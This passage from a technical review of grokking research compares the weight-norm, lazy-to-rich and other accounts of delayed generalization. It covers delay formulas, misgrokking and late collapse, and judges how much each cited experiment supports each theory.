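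The two papers also give different reasons for enlarging the weights. In *Omnigrok*, the map of reduced losses guided the choice. An appendix to *Towards Understanding Grokking* justifies it by citing *Omnigrok* and two older papers, from 2019 and 2020, by Zhi-Qin John Xu, Yaoyu Zhang and others, which found that networks with large starting weights fit their training data easily but generalize poorly. A well-read researcher could therefore have expected the long stretch of perfect training accuracy and bad test accuracy on MNIST without any theory of grokking. As described in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, neither older paper reports the late recovery in test accuracy, which seems to have been new.

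The theory entails the recovery if the training and test curves differ at large norms, the network starts in the region where they differ, and some regularization is present but weak. Liu and colleagues measured the first condition, on the same dataset and with the same kind of network, rather than deriving it from the theory. The theory also gives no way to calculate w_c in advance, so they had to use the map to decide how large α should be. Once they had found that networks with a large norm fit 1,000 images and fail on new ones, while networks with a moderate norm do well on both, the only thing left to predict was the path between the two. That prediction could still have failed, because the network might have gone directly to a good solution, or it might have lost its fit to the training data as its weights shrank without finding anything better.

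The rival explanations of the time were a drift toward flat regions of the loss and a random wandering among solutions. Both are compatible with grokking on MNIST, but neither involves the size of the starting weights, so the case belongs in the third row of the likelihood table. A reader in September 2022 who knew the older work on large starting weights, and knew that weight decay is a standard remedy for overfitting that works by shrinking weights, might have given a late recovery an even chance. In that case the likelihood ratio could not exceed 2, even if the theory had made the recovery certain. The freedom to choose α pushes the ratio closer to 1, since any sensible experimenter who failed at one value would have tried another.

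The fixed-norm experiment does better by this measure. Power and colleagues had shown that weight decay helps, which gave some reason to expect that smaller weights would shorten the delay. But nobody had reason to expect that holding the norm constant would nearly eliminate the delay, and the experiment used the task on which grokking was best established.

Liu and colleagues' MNIST claim was also imprecise, since they predicted a delay but not how long it would last or how accurate the network would become. The theory's only numerical consequence is that the time to generalize should be inversely proportional to λ.

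Other groups have since reproduced the MNIST effect. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reused all three non-arithmetic tasks to test a method for shortening the delay. The method keeps a running average of past gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, and adds a multiple of that average to each new gradient. This strengthens the slowly changing part of the gradient. On MNIST, the baseline run of a three-layer ReLU network replicated the delay without this method and ended at 89.8% test accuracy. The method cut the delay by a factor of 22 and raised final accuracy to 91.2%. However, the accelerated run used a weight decay of 2.0, and strong decay also shortens the delay under the LU account, so the gradient method may not account for the whole speedup.

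Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, repeated the experiment with a smaller network of two layers and 250 hidden units, trained on 1,000 images with the squared error at α = 8. Test accuracy again rose long after training accuracy, and five more random starts gave nearly the same curves. But when they compared several optimizers, they found that the weight norm could rise, fall or stay level while the network generalized, whereas the LU mechanism requires it to fall. Their replication therefore supports the method for producing grokking in *Omnigrok* but counts against its explanation, at least as a general one. They favour the account of Kumar and colleagues, in which the network leaves a phase where its internal features barely change.

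They also trained with cross-entropy loss on the same 200 images at α = 100, and test accuracy levelled off at about 55% before jumping to 75%. When they increased the size of the training set, they could no longer produce the effect. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifying images, but practitioners don't normally train on only 200 images from weights a hundred times the default size, so they are unlikely to run into this kind of grokking by accident.

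In that narrow setting, however, the network did what Liu and colleagues had described. The training loss was zero to machine precision, so the data no longer influenced the weights. Only weight decay still acted on them, the norm shrank, and the test accuracy rose. Different optimizers gave nearly the same curves, as one would expect if weight decay alone was changing the weights. With the squared error, where the delay is much easier to produce, Jiang and colleagues found that the network could generalize without any fall in the norm.

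## The length of the delay, and misgrokking

The account that Liu and colleagues gave of grokking on MNIST also implies how long the delay should last. Once a network has fitted its training data, weight decay is almost the only thing still changing its weights, so after n steps at learning rate η the norm is about w₀e^(−ηλn), where w₀ is the norm at the start. The network generalizes when the norm reaches w_c, the bottom of the U. Solving for n gives the delay in steps:

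n ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

Some of the MNIST runs start with weights at nine times the default scale. If w_c is the norm at the default scale, the delay at η = 0.001 is about 2,200 steps for λ = 1 and 22,000 for λ = 0.1, since ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Halving w_c would increase the delay at λ = 1 only to about 2,900 steps. This weak dependence on w_c is useful because the theory offers no way to calculate w_c in advance.

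In the simple model of ordinary addition, the positions of the numbers have to change as well as the norm, and the calculation has two stages. The norm first falls until the training loss begins to counteract the decrease. The network then drifts more slowly along the edge of the low-loss region until the positions form an evenly spaced row. Less training data tilts that edge and lengthens the drift. Both stages take a time proportional to 1/(ηλ).

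### How well the formula fits

Liu and colleagues found that in the teacher-student task, with α = 2, the number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to λ between 0.03 and 1, while the number of steps to 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ. For a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the inverse proportionality held over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some random starts consistently took longer than others, but the inverse proportionality held for each.

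On MNIST, with α = 9 and 1,000 images, the formula held only for λ between roughly 0.1 and 1. Stronger weight decay disrupted training. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts, which Liu and colleagues suggest may be due to implicit regularization. The formula gives an infinite delay at λ = 0, so if any other process leads to generalization, it must do so before weight decay does when λ is small enough.

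Researchers already knew part of this. Power and colleagues had shown that weight decay helps. Aitor Lewkowycz and Guy Gur-Ari had observed in 2020 that networks reach their best test performance after a number of steps proportional to 1/λ, and Liu and colleagues point out the similarity. Liu and colleagues added the logarithm of the norm ratio and the claim that the delay is the time the norm takes to fall from one value to the other. Their tests of the 1/λ rule do not check these additions.

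In March 2026, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, put measured norms into a formula of this kind. They trained one-layer transformers on half of the table, in most cases for addition, and counted the delay from 99% training accuracy to 99% validation accuracy. They state their law as

delay ∝ (1/γ) × ln(w_mem² / w_post²)

where w_mem is the norm at memorization, w_post is the norm after grokking and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. They prove the law up to a constant factor, under assumptions that include a roughly linear network near the solutions that fit the training data.

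The constant factor matters when comparing the law with experiments. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay alone reduces the weights by 0.1% per step and the squared norm by 0.2%. The measured squared norm fell by about 0.14% per step. Truong and colleagues compare this with 0.1% and conclude that AdamW speeds up the contraction by 41%. The correct comparison is with 0.2%, so the contraction was slower than under weight decay alone, presumably because the loss gradient opposed it.

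With γ = 2ηλ, the squares in the law cancel out and it becomes the formula of Liu and colleagues, with the norm at memorization as the starting point. The table applies this formula to the published norms. Truong and colleagues report the delays in the first four rows only in normalized form, so the delays shown here are calculated from those values.

| Run (η = 0.001) | w_mem / w_post | Delay by the formula (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
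|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97, λ = 0.1 | 2.6 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| Addition modulo 97, λ = 0.3 | 3.3 | 3,950 | 4,200 |
| Addition modulo 97, λ = 0.5 | 3.3 | 2,400 | 2,150 |
| Addition modulo 97, λ = 1 | 3.1 | 1,140 | 990 |
| Addition modulo 53, λ = 1 | 5.3 | 1,680 | 2,090 |
| Addition modulo 127, λ = 1 | 2.7 | 1,000 | 590 |
| Multiplication modulo 97, λ = 1 | 4.9 | 1,600 | 3,320 |

The first four rows are a good result for a formula with no adjustable constant. Truong and colleagues make their result look worse by comparing total training times, which differ by a factor of 6, not 10, between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. These totals include the time to memorize, which is about half of the total at λ = 1. The delay itself differs by a factor of about 12.

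The formula fits the other rows less well. Between the moduli 53 and 127, the measured delay falls by a factor of 3.6, while the predicted delay falls by a factor of only 1.7. Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 across the moduli, but two quantities can be correlated without falling by similar amounts. They also describe the longer delay on multiplication as a direct consequence of its larger norm ratio, but the delay was about 3.5 times as long as for addition, and the norms account for an increase of only 20–40%.

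The dependence on the learning rate fits the theory worst. Lowering η by a factor of 20 should lengthen training by about the same factor, but the total time rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of nearly 120. Truong and colleagues report R² = 0.92 for a straight-line fit of total time against 1/η, though the line gives a negative number of steps at the two highest learning rates. When they varied η and λ together, the product of total time, η and λ should have been constant, but its standard deviation was 2.7 times its mean.

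The formula also fails at large λ. At λ = 2 only three of ten runs grokked, after more than 40,000 steps, and at λ = 5 none did. At λ = 0.01 none grokked within 15,000 steps, but the formula gives a delay of roughly 100,000 steps there, so those runs were too short to test it.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) failed in all runs at λ = 1 because weight decay drove the weights toward zero before the network could memorize anything. Truong and colleagues suggest that grokking may depend fundamentally on the optimizer, but other researchers had already produced grokking in 2023 with plain gradient descent and a much smaller λ.

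A more basic problem is that w_post, the final norm, can be measured only after the network has grokked. If the norm falls exponentially at a known rate from a known start, the time it takes to reach its observed end point follows almost by definition. Truong and colleagues also tried to forecast the delay by estimating the rate and the final norm from the first 100 steps after memorization. In 60 runs with identical settings, the forecast's average error was 34.6%, and it overestimated the delay in 57 of them. The delays varied between runs by about 19%, so guessing the average of a few earlier runs would typically have been off by only about 15%. The forecast, however, needs no earlier runs.

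### How much the delay law counts

The law fits the third row of the likelihood table when the alternatives are the explanations that existed in early 2022, since neither random wandering nor a drift toward flat regions gives a reason for exact proportionality to 1/λ. It provides almost no evidence against other theories in which weight decay drives the transition, because if weight decay is the only influence on the weights, the only time scale available is 1/(ηλ), whatever happens inside the network. The 2020 result also made the proportionality less surprising.

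Liu and colleagues derived and tested the formula in the same paper, but they present the grid of λ values as a test. The proportionality could have failed, and it partly did on MNIST. The 1/λ rule is also precise, and an independent group, Truong and colleagues, found the same rule for the delay on addition.

The logarithm depends on the extra assumption that w_c is a fixed property of the task and the network. Truong and colleagues measured a norm after grokking of about 44 at λ = 0.1 and about 16 at λ = 1, which counts against this assumption because the norm the network shrinks to depends on λ.

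### Why a network would switch suddenly

The formula does not explain why test accuracy jumps instead of rising gradually, or why a smaller norm helps at all. Kaifeng Lyu, Jikai Jin and colleagues addressed both questions in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* by proving what a network computes before and after the switch when its starting weights are large and its weight decay is small.

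They consider networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is typically the number of layers. Suppose that L = 2, the initial weights are scaled by α = 100, and the output starts at zero. The scale multiplies the effect of small relative weight changes by 100² = 10,000, so relative changes of about one part in 10,000 are enough to move the outputs by 1. With changes that small, the network's response to each weight stays almost constant, so training only finds a linear rule on fixed features, called a kernel predictor. In classification, this rule has the widest margin, meaning the largest gap between the classes.

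Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the scale as αe^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. When the scale has fallen to 10, the network needs relative changes of about 1% to fit the data. When it reaches 1, the network can no longer fit the data without changing its features substantially. This happens at

t ≈ (1/λ) × ln α

After that, the network has to fit the training data while weight decay pushes the weight norm down. It moves toward the smallest-norm weights that fit the data, which in classification means the widest margin for a given norm.

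Lyu and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the network is still at the kernel predictor at any fixed fraction of this time below 1, such as 95%, but is close to a solution of the second kind by any fixed multiple above 1, such as 105%. The switch is therefore abrupt compared with the wait before it. Liu and colleagues found the same formula, with w_c at about α = 1, but they read the turning point off a map of losses, while Lyu and colleagues derive it.

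The proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps, not AdamW, and requires smooth networks, which excludes ReLU. The late solution satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm but need not have the smallest norm. The paper also reports that, without weight decay, a network learning modular addition still generalizes, but gradually, and can take exponentially longer to do so than to fit the training data.

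In one experiment, they hid 95% of the entries of a multiplication table for the numbers 0 to 96 and trained a model to fill them in. They prove that the early solution reproduces the known entries and their mirror images (4 × 3 if 3 × 4 is known) and puts zero everywhere else. The late solution should recover the whole table, because the table has a very simple structure. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the formula puts the switch at about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, and the test loss fell sharply after about a million. The predicted time is therefore too short by a factor of about four, although the theorem only covers the limit of large α.

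### Misgrokking

The theorem doesn't imply that the late solution generalizes better than the early one. Which one generalizes depends on the data, so Lyu and colleagues looked for data that would reverse the usual order.

The classifier is very simple. It takes d numbers, x₁ to x_d, and adds them up with a weight of u_k² − v_k² on each x_k. The sign of the sum gives the class. Training adjusts the values u_k and v_k, which all start at α. The early solution is the classifier with the widest margin in ordinary distance, which typically spreads its weight over many inputs. In the late phase, weight decay minimizes the sum of u_k² + v_k². For a weight of size m, u_k² + v_k² is smallest when either u_k or v_k is zero, and it then equals m. Training therefore minimizes the sum of the absolute weights, which favours classifiers that rely on a few inputs.

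This produces grokking if only a few inputs matter. In a run with 256 training examples and 100,000 inputs, three of which determined the class, test accuracy stayed low and then jumped to 100%. This run does not test the time formula, because its starting norm was 128. That is about 0.29 for each of the 200,000 parameters if they all start equal, so ln α is negative.

For the reverse case, Lyu and colleagues drew a random direction that depends slightly on every input and moved the two classes apart along it, leaving a gap 25 times the random spread of the points. With 32 training points, the classifier at first learned this direction and reached 100% test accuracy. A classifier that uses only a few inputs can also separate the 32 training points, but it fails on new ones. After more training, test accuracy dropped suddenly to nearly 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. They called this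 misgrokking.

The theory probably came before the observation, even though both appear in the same paper, because nobody would have had a reason to choose these data without the theory. Earlier work had described both solutions for this kind of classifier, and practitioners knew that too much training can harm test accuracy. The sudden fall from perfect test accuracy to chance, with the training data unchanged, seems to have been new.

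Rival theories gave little reason to expect misgrokking. In the LU account, test accuracy should rise as weights shrink from a large norm toward the good range. If the norm shrank too far, the network should lose its fit to the training data as well. Misgrokking therefore belongs close to the second row of the likelihood table, which covers risky predictions.

But the experiment was unlikely to fail. The theorem applies to this classifier, so the only open questions were whether α was large enough and whether the late solution fails on these data, which Lyu and colleagues had argued but not proved. The prediction specified the direction of the change, but they did not compare the time of the fall with the formula. The result is good evidence that the theorem describes networks of ordinary finite size, but weak evidence about transformers or image classifiers, on which they did not demonstrate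 misgrokking.

### Collapse long after grokking

Test accuracy can also collapse on unchanged data in the networks normally used to study grokking. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (June 2025) reported this for MNIST. Prakash and Martin (2026) extended the work to modular addition in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They call the effect anti-grokking.

Prakash and Martin's MNIST setup is close to that of Liu and colleagues. Both use 1,000 images, α = 8 and the squared error, but Prakash and Martin train without weight decay and for ten million steps. Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around a million and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They describe this as a return to chance, although chance on MNIST would be 10%. In the transformer trained on modular addition, test accuracy also collapsed after grokking.

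Weight decay of λ = 0.01 mostly prevented the collapse on MNIST, where accuracy dipped slightly and then stayed near its peak. At the learning rate of 0.0005, even this small λ would halve the weights every 140,000 steps if nothing opposed it, or about 70 times during the run. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes the same late fall in accuracy on MNIST, which was again larger without weight decay.

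This collapse resembles misgrokking, but the theorem of Lyu and colleagues did not predict it. The switch in their theorem occurs at (1/λ) ln α, which is infinite when λ = 0, so it never happens without weight decay. Stronger weight decay should also bring misgrokking on sooner, but here it nearly removed the collapse. The LU account does not predict the collapse either. It implies that without regularization the weights stay where they are, so the network should neither generalize nor collapse.

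Prakash and Martin say that the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues does not predict the collapse either, because it relies on weight decay. This criticism is fair for the runs without weight decay (λ = 0). The theory does predict ungrokking, a loss of generalization that occurs only when the training set is made smaller.

Prakash and Martin credit SETOL, a theory Martin developed with Christopher Hinrichs. They randomly shuffle the entries of a layer's weight matrix and compute its eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. For ordinary random entries, the eigenvalues stay below a known limit. An eigenvalue far above that limit, which they call a correlation trap, can mean that a few individual weights have become extremely large. In one collapsed network, a first-layer weight had reached −14.8. They found no traps before or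 during grokking, but several once accuracy collapsed.

SETOL implies that a network with such traps generalizes badly. As Prakash and Martin present it, the theory does not imply that a network that has grokked will develop traps after another million steps, so it does not predict the collapse. Traps also appeared in the runs with weight decay, where accuracy barely fell.

Their second indicator is an exponent that describes the distribution of a layer's eigenvalues and should be about 2 in a network that generalizes well. It fell below 2 during the collapse in the MNIST network and rose above 2 in the modular addition network. Prakash and Martin count both changes as signs of the collapse, which makes the indicator harder to refute.

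Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, derive a temporary setback in generalization that requires neither weight decay nor large starting weights. Their model is a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant offset. Early in training, all examples influence the offset. Later, only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and if most of those belong to one class, they push the offset away from the value that generalizes best. Vedantam and colleagues call this phase unlearning. It ends because the weights keep growing while the offset stays bounded, so the offset matters less and less. The model therefore recovers and cannot end in a collapse like the one on MNIST.

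## Grokking while the weight norm rises

In the linear model of Vedantam and colleagues, test accuracy recovers because the weights keep growing. The LU account, by contrast, claims on a strict reading that a network that has memorized its data has too large a weight norm and generalizes when the norm falls into the good range around w_c. One clear case of a network that memorizes first, generalizes later and ends with a larger norm would refute this as a general explanation. Starting below the good range could not explain such a case, because the L-shaped training loss curve is high there and the network could not have memorized its data.

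In October 2023 Kumar and colleagues reported two cases of grokking while the weight norm rises. In their rival account, a network first fits its training data with nearly fixed features and learns useful features only later.

### Lazy and rich training

A network's output f depends on the input x and the weights w. Close to the starting weights w₀, it is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

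where ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. Training is lazy if this approximation holds throughout, so that the responses act as fixed features, as in the early phase of the theorem of Lyu and colleagues. Training is rich if the responses themselves change substantially.

Kumar and colleagues control how lazy training is by multiplying the network's output by a constant, the laziness parameter. They call it α, but it is written s here because α already stands for the initialization scale. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and outputs s(w² − 1). To output 1 with s = 100, the weight only has to rise to 1.005, which changes the slope of w² by 0.5%. With s = 1, it has to rise to 1.41, which changes the slope by 41%. A large s therefore makes training lazy.

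A lazy network learns some patterns much more easily than others, depending on its neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of their lists of responses. Kumar and colleagues set three conditions for grokking. The network must start lazy, and its initial kernel must suit the task badly, so that the early fit does not generalize. The training set must also be large enough for a network that learns features to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

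### Two networks whose norm rises

The main example is a regression task whose inputs are lists of D random numbers. The target is half the square of the input's projection onto a fixed direction β. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum h of the inputs and outputs h + (ε/2)h², where ε sets how much of the needed curvature is available from the start. The network averages these outputs and multiplies the average by s.

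Kumar and colleagues derive in their appendix that the initial kernel gives linear functions a strength of 1/D and quadratic functions only 2ε²/D². A lazy network therefore needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, while earlier work had shown that a network that learns features can learn it from about D. Ignoring constants, a lazy start at D = 100 should lead to a late recovery when there are between 100 and 10,000 examples. They say they chose the task because of this gap.

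The network was trained with plain gradient descent and no regularization. With 120 examples, the test loss first rose because the network was fitting linear functions unrelated to the target. It fell later, as the hidden units turned toward β. With 50 examples the network never generalized, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. The weight norm rose during training.

The norm may rise because of the set-up. According to an appendix, large values of s require subtracting the network's starting output from its later output. If that was done here, the network can match the target exactly only if the average squared length of the hidden units' weight vectors grows by |β|²/(sε), so no perfect solution exists at or below the starting norm. This means the direction in which the norm moves depends on the task and the set-up, but the example is no less of a problem for the strict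 norm account. The task has no natural measure of accuracy, so the delay appears only in the loss.

The second example is closer to the original experiments. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using 476 pairs (90% of the table) for training and the other 53 for testing. They used squared error, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100, and no weight decay. In a run of this kind, training accuracy was perfect by about epoch 2,000, and the network generalized around epoch 3,000 to 4,000 while its weight norm rose. Other small primes gave the same curves. The delay is much shorter than in the runs of Nanda and colleagues, but the rise in the norm is clear and contradicts the strict account.

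Grokking had been observed without weight decay before October 2023. Power and colleagues used none in their division run, and Kumar and colleagues note that their own results agree with those of Andrey Gromov, who had studied modular arithmetic in January of that year. Kumar and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that no existing theory could explain grokking with a rising norm. Neither the May 2022 theory of structured representations nor the March 2023 proposal that better patterns take longer to learn depends on the norm falling.

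Later experiments have found rising norms elsewhere. In the MNIST network that Prakash and Martin trained without weight decay, the norm grew throughout both the late improvement and the eventual collapse, so a rising norm did not distinguish the two. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports a similar result on MNIST with a modified loss and concludes that a falling norm is "neither necessary nor universally diagnostic of grokking".

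### Why large starting weights fit both accounts

Enlarging the starting weights can make training lazy, as can widening the network, shrinking the labels or multiplying the output. In two-layer networks, Kumar and colleagues found that enlarging the weights by a factor of 3 has about the same effect as multiplying the output by 9. They argue that Liu and colleagues saw grokking on MNIST because large weights had made the network lazy, and that the good range of norms played no part.

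To test this, they kept the enlarged weights on MNIST and changed only s. The delay shrank smoothly as s fell and was gone at s = 0.0001. In Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, it was gone at s = 0.15.

These experiments favour laziness over the norm less than they seem to. A network with a small s needs larger weights to fit its data, so on the LU account, lowering s raises w_c, and a starting norm that used to be too large may now lie inside the good range. Grokking on MNIST from enlarged weights doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, since both predict it.

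The same paper weakens one piece of evidence that both groups use. Kumar and colleagues show that on the teacher-student task, the training and test losses fall together, and that the delay in accuracy appears or disappears depending on how large an error still counts as correct.

The lazy-to-rich account is least convincing for the transformers in which researchers first studied grokking. Kumar and colleagues report that the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, trained with AdamW and weight decay, soon departs from its linear approximation and still groks. They conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism". *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) places the transition before the end of memorization in its own AdamW experiments and calls its norm-based analysis compatible with the lazy-to-rich account. Even if the two are compatible, the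 transition cannot explain the delay between memorization and generalization if useful features already exist when the network finishes memorizing.

### Rounding errors

Kumar and colleagues obtained their counterexamples with squared-error loss. Nanda and colleagues found that with the more common cross-entropy loss, networks often fail to generalize without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to rounding errors in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

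Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps 24 binary digits, so adding anything smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Cross-entropy compares the exponential of the right answer's logit with the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Once the right logit exceeds each of the others by about 16, rounding drops the other exponentials from the sum, and the computed loss is exactly zero. The part of the gradient that comes from the right answer then vanishes, and learning mostly stops. Training pushes networks toward this state because, after memorization, most of the gradient only scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answer.

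Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 40% of the addition table modulo 113, without regularization. With the ordinary loss, test accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive logits, which prevents the rounding, the network grokked while its weight norm increased substantially. The same change also produced grokking on two other standard tasks. With somewhat larger training sets, networks with the ordinary loss began to generalize but stopped when the rounding set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic.

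This is better evidence than Kumar and colleagues' small networks that grokking doesn't require the weight norm to fall, because it covers the usual loss and a task close to the one Nanda and colleagues used. It may also explain why they found that no generalizing mechanism formed without weight decay, since on small training sets the rounding begins before the network makes any progress on the test pairs.

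The result only partly supports the lazy-to-rich account. Prieto and colleagues point out that the account does not explain why these tasks make networks lazy, or why deeper networks and networks trained with cross-entropy often need weight decay. They attribute the delay to logit growth. When they removed the part of the gradient that only scales the logits, the network generalized without a long period of overfitting.

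In June 2026, Truong separated the effect of the weight norm from that of the logit scale by holding the norm fixed and varying only the temperature, a number that divides the logits. Under cross-entropy, this produced the same range of delays as changing the norm had. The logit scale accounted for 97% of the variation in the delay, and the norm added only 1–2%. Under squared error, the norm affected the delay through some other mechanism. Dividing the logits by a temperature is the same operation as lowering s, so this result is compatible with both laziness and Prieto and colleagues' account.

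### A faster route through the lazy phase

Jiang and colleagues derived a new test from the lazy-to-rich account. A lazy network learns each pattern at a rate proportional to the pattern's strength in the kernel, so weak patterns take a long time to learn. If the delay is the time spent learning these weak patterns, an optimizer that evens out the rates should shorten it. They used the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which changes a rate k into k/(k + μ) for a constant μ. With μ = 0.001, rates of 1 and 0.001 become 0.999 and 0.5, which shrinks the gap from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of about 2.

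The method shortened the delay on modular addition, on MNIST, and on the regression task of Kumar and colleagues, where the delay no longer depended on s. But the networks often ended with worse test accuracy. A two-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic without weight decay began to generalize sooner but stalled at 45%, while the same network reached 100% with Adam. On MNIST, switching to AdamW after 2,000 steps recovered the lost accuracy.

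Jiang and colleagues call this strong evidence for a lazy-to-rich transition. However, any theory in which the useful patterns are slow to learn would predict a shorter delay with an optimizer that speeds up slow patterns. In addition, if the lazy solution generalizes badly, reaching it sooner should help only if the network also leaves it sooner, but Jiang and colleagues say their method tends to keep networks near the lazy regime. The stall at 45% fits the lazy-to-rich account better than the speedup does.

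### Delays in nearly linear models

In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) prove that grokking can occur without weight decay in a model simple enough for them to calculate the delay. The label is +1 or −1. One input, the signal, equals the label times a small number ε, and the other d inputs are noise. The model multiplies the signal by a product of two weights, u × v, and adds a weighted sum of the noise inputs.

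The noise weights soon fit most of the training labels through chance correlations, which don't help on new examples. The clue's contribution, θ = εuv, grows slowly at first because its growth rate is proportional to its size. Without weight decay, the model reaches a given test accuracy after a time of about

t ≈ 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)) × ln[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))]

where n is the number of training examples, θ₀ is the value of θ at the start, and δ is the value it needs for that accuracy. Gning and Dohmatob ran experiments with n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01. For 95% test accuracy, δ is 0.83. If the clue starts at θ₀ = 0.01, the formula gives 500 × 6.2, or about 3,100 units of time, and halving ε doubles it. In the experiments, the measured delays agreed with the theory and grew in proportion to ln(1/θ₀), as it requires.

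During the plateau, u and v are about 1 and the noise weights have a norm of about 3. Once the model has generalized, u and v are about 10 and the noise weights are close to zero, so the total norm has risen from a little over 3 to about 14. Weight decay works against generalization here because it shrinks u and v. In the experiments, λ = 0.001 was enough to keep the model from ever reaching 95%.

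Gning and Dohmatob describe their result as similar in spirit to the lazy-to-rich account, since a quick fit precedes slow learning of the useful feature. The model of Vedantam and colleagues is a problem for that account because it has no features to learn. Its recovery is slow because its norm grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But accuracy on ordinary test points reached 100% within about 100 epochs. It took about 100,000 epochs only on a test set concentrated near the boundary between the classes, and Vedantam and colleagues write that they "do not observe grokking in its usual form". Their result shows that a delay can arise without feature learning, but not that the delay arises this way in networks that grok.

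### What survives of the norm account

The experiments refute the claim that a network can only grok when its norm falls, but they do not show that the norm is irrelevant under weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, for a given network, task and λ, grokking occurs at the same norm to within a few percent. At λ = 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok by a factor of seven, while the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared five networks of the same width and found that the norm at grokking varied by 14.5%.

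However, the critical norm for a given task varies with λ. In the first of these studies it was about 49 at λ = 3, 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3. This would happen if the norm were falling toward the level at which weight decay and the loss balance, and the network generalized near the end of that descent. The norm would then track the process well without causing it. Still, Liu and colleagues almost removed the delay by holding the norm constant, which is evidence that the norm can control the delay. Truong's result suggests that, under cross-entropy, it does so mainly through the size of the logits.

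The norm account is no longer the only explanation for the rule that the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives the rule from the lazy-to-rich account for networks trained with squared error and weight decay. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the remaining error is relatively larger for patterns that are hard to learn with the kernel. This imbalance keeps changing the features after memorization. An 84 × 90 grid of networks with different learning rates and weight decays reproduced the rule.

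### What the lazy-to-rich account foresaw

Kumar and colleagues published the theory and the experiments together. The theory probably came first for the regression task, because the known gap between D and D² examples is the only obvious reason to choose that task.

They also tested random inputs, using as labels the patterns that are easiest, 70th easiest and 100th easiest for the initial kernel to learn. The network generalized at once on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th. The table sorts these and their other results.

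| Result | Foreseen or explained afterwards | What rival accounts implied |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on the regression task at intermediate training-set sizes | Foreseen | Nothing specific |
| Delay on labels of middling difficulty | Foreseen in outline; they found the 70th pattern by trial | Nothing specific |
| Starting the weights slightly closer to the solution removes the delay | Foreseen | Most would agree |
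| A larger s restores a delay that stronger weight decay had removed | Foreseen in direction | The LU account agrees if a larger s lowers w_c |
| Norm rises during grokking | Neither; the account allows a rise or a fall | The strict norm account rules it out |
| Grokking on MNIST from enlarged weights | Explained afterwards | The LU account had led to it |
| Delay proportional to 1/λ | Explained afterwards | The LU account had implied it |

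Kumar and colleagues write that their theory "exactly predicts" the effect of λ on the delay, but this is accommodation, because Liu and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues had already published the effect. The argument by Kumar and colleagues rests on a 2020 theorem about how quickly weight decay changes the kernel.

The rising norm is strong evidence against the strict norm account but only weak evidence for the lazy-to-rich account. If, to use invented numbers, the lazy-to-rich account gives a rise a 50% chance and the strict norm account gives it 5%, to allow for experimental error, the likelihood ratio is 10. Compared with the proposal that better patterns take longer to learn, which also allows the norm to move in either direction, the ratio is about 1. The predicted delay on the regression task is more distinctive, and it belongs in the third row of the likelihood table because the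 rival theories implied nothing about it. However, researchers already knew that lazy networks need far more data on such tasks, so someone who had read that work and trained a lazy network for long enough would have had a fair chance of finding the delay.

The account predicts whether s and the fit between kernel and task lengthen or shorten the delay, but not how long the delay lasts. Kumar and colleagues concede that they do not sharply characterize how much data or training time the transition requires. Other groups have confirmed the predicted directions. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the increase in delay with s on the regression task and on modular addition.

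## Ungrokking, the return from generalization to memorization

The lazy-to-rich account describes how a network comes to generalize late, but doesn't explain why it might later stop generalizing. Varma and colleagues had published a theory a month earlier, in September 2023, that does explain this. It implies that a network that has grokked will go back to memorizing if training continues on a small enough part of its data. They tested this on addition modulo 113, and test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. They called this reversal ungrokking.

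### Two circuits that compete for weight norm

Varma and colleagues assume that two families of circuits can fit the training data. A generalizing circuit, such as the angle-addition mechanism for modular addition, also answers the test pairs correctly. A memorizing circuit stores the answers to the training pairs and gives wrong answers elsewhere. The network's output is the sum of the circuits' logits.

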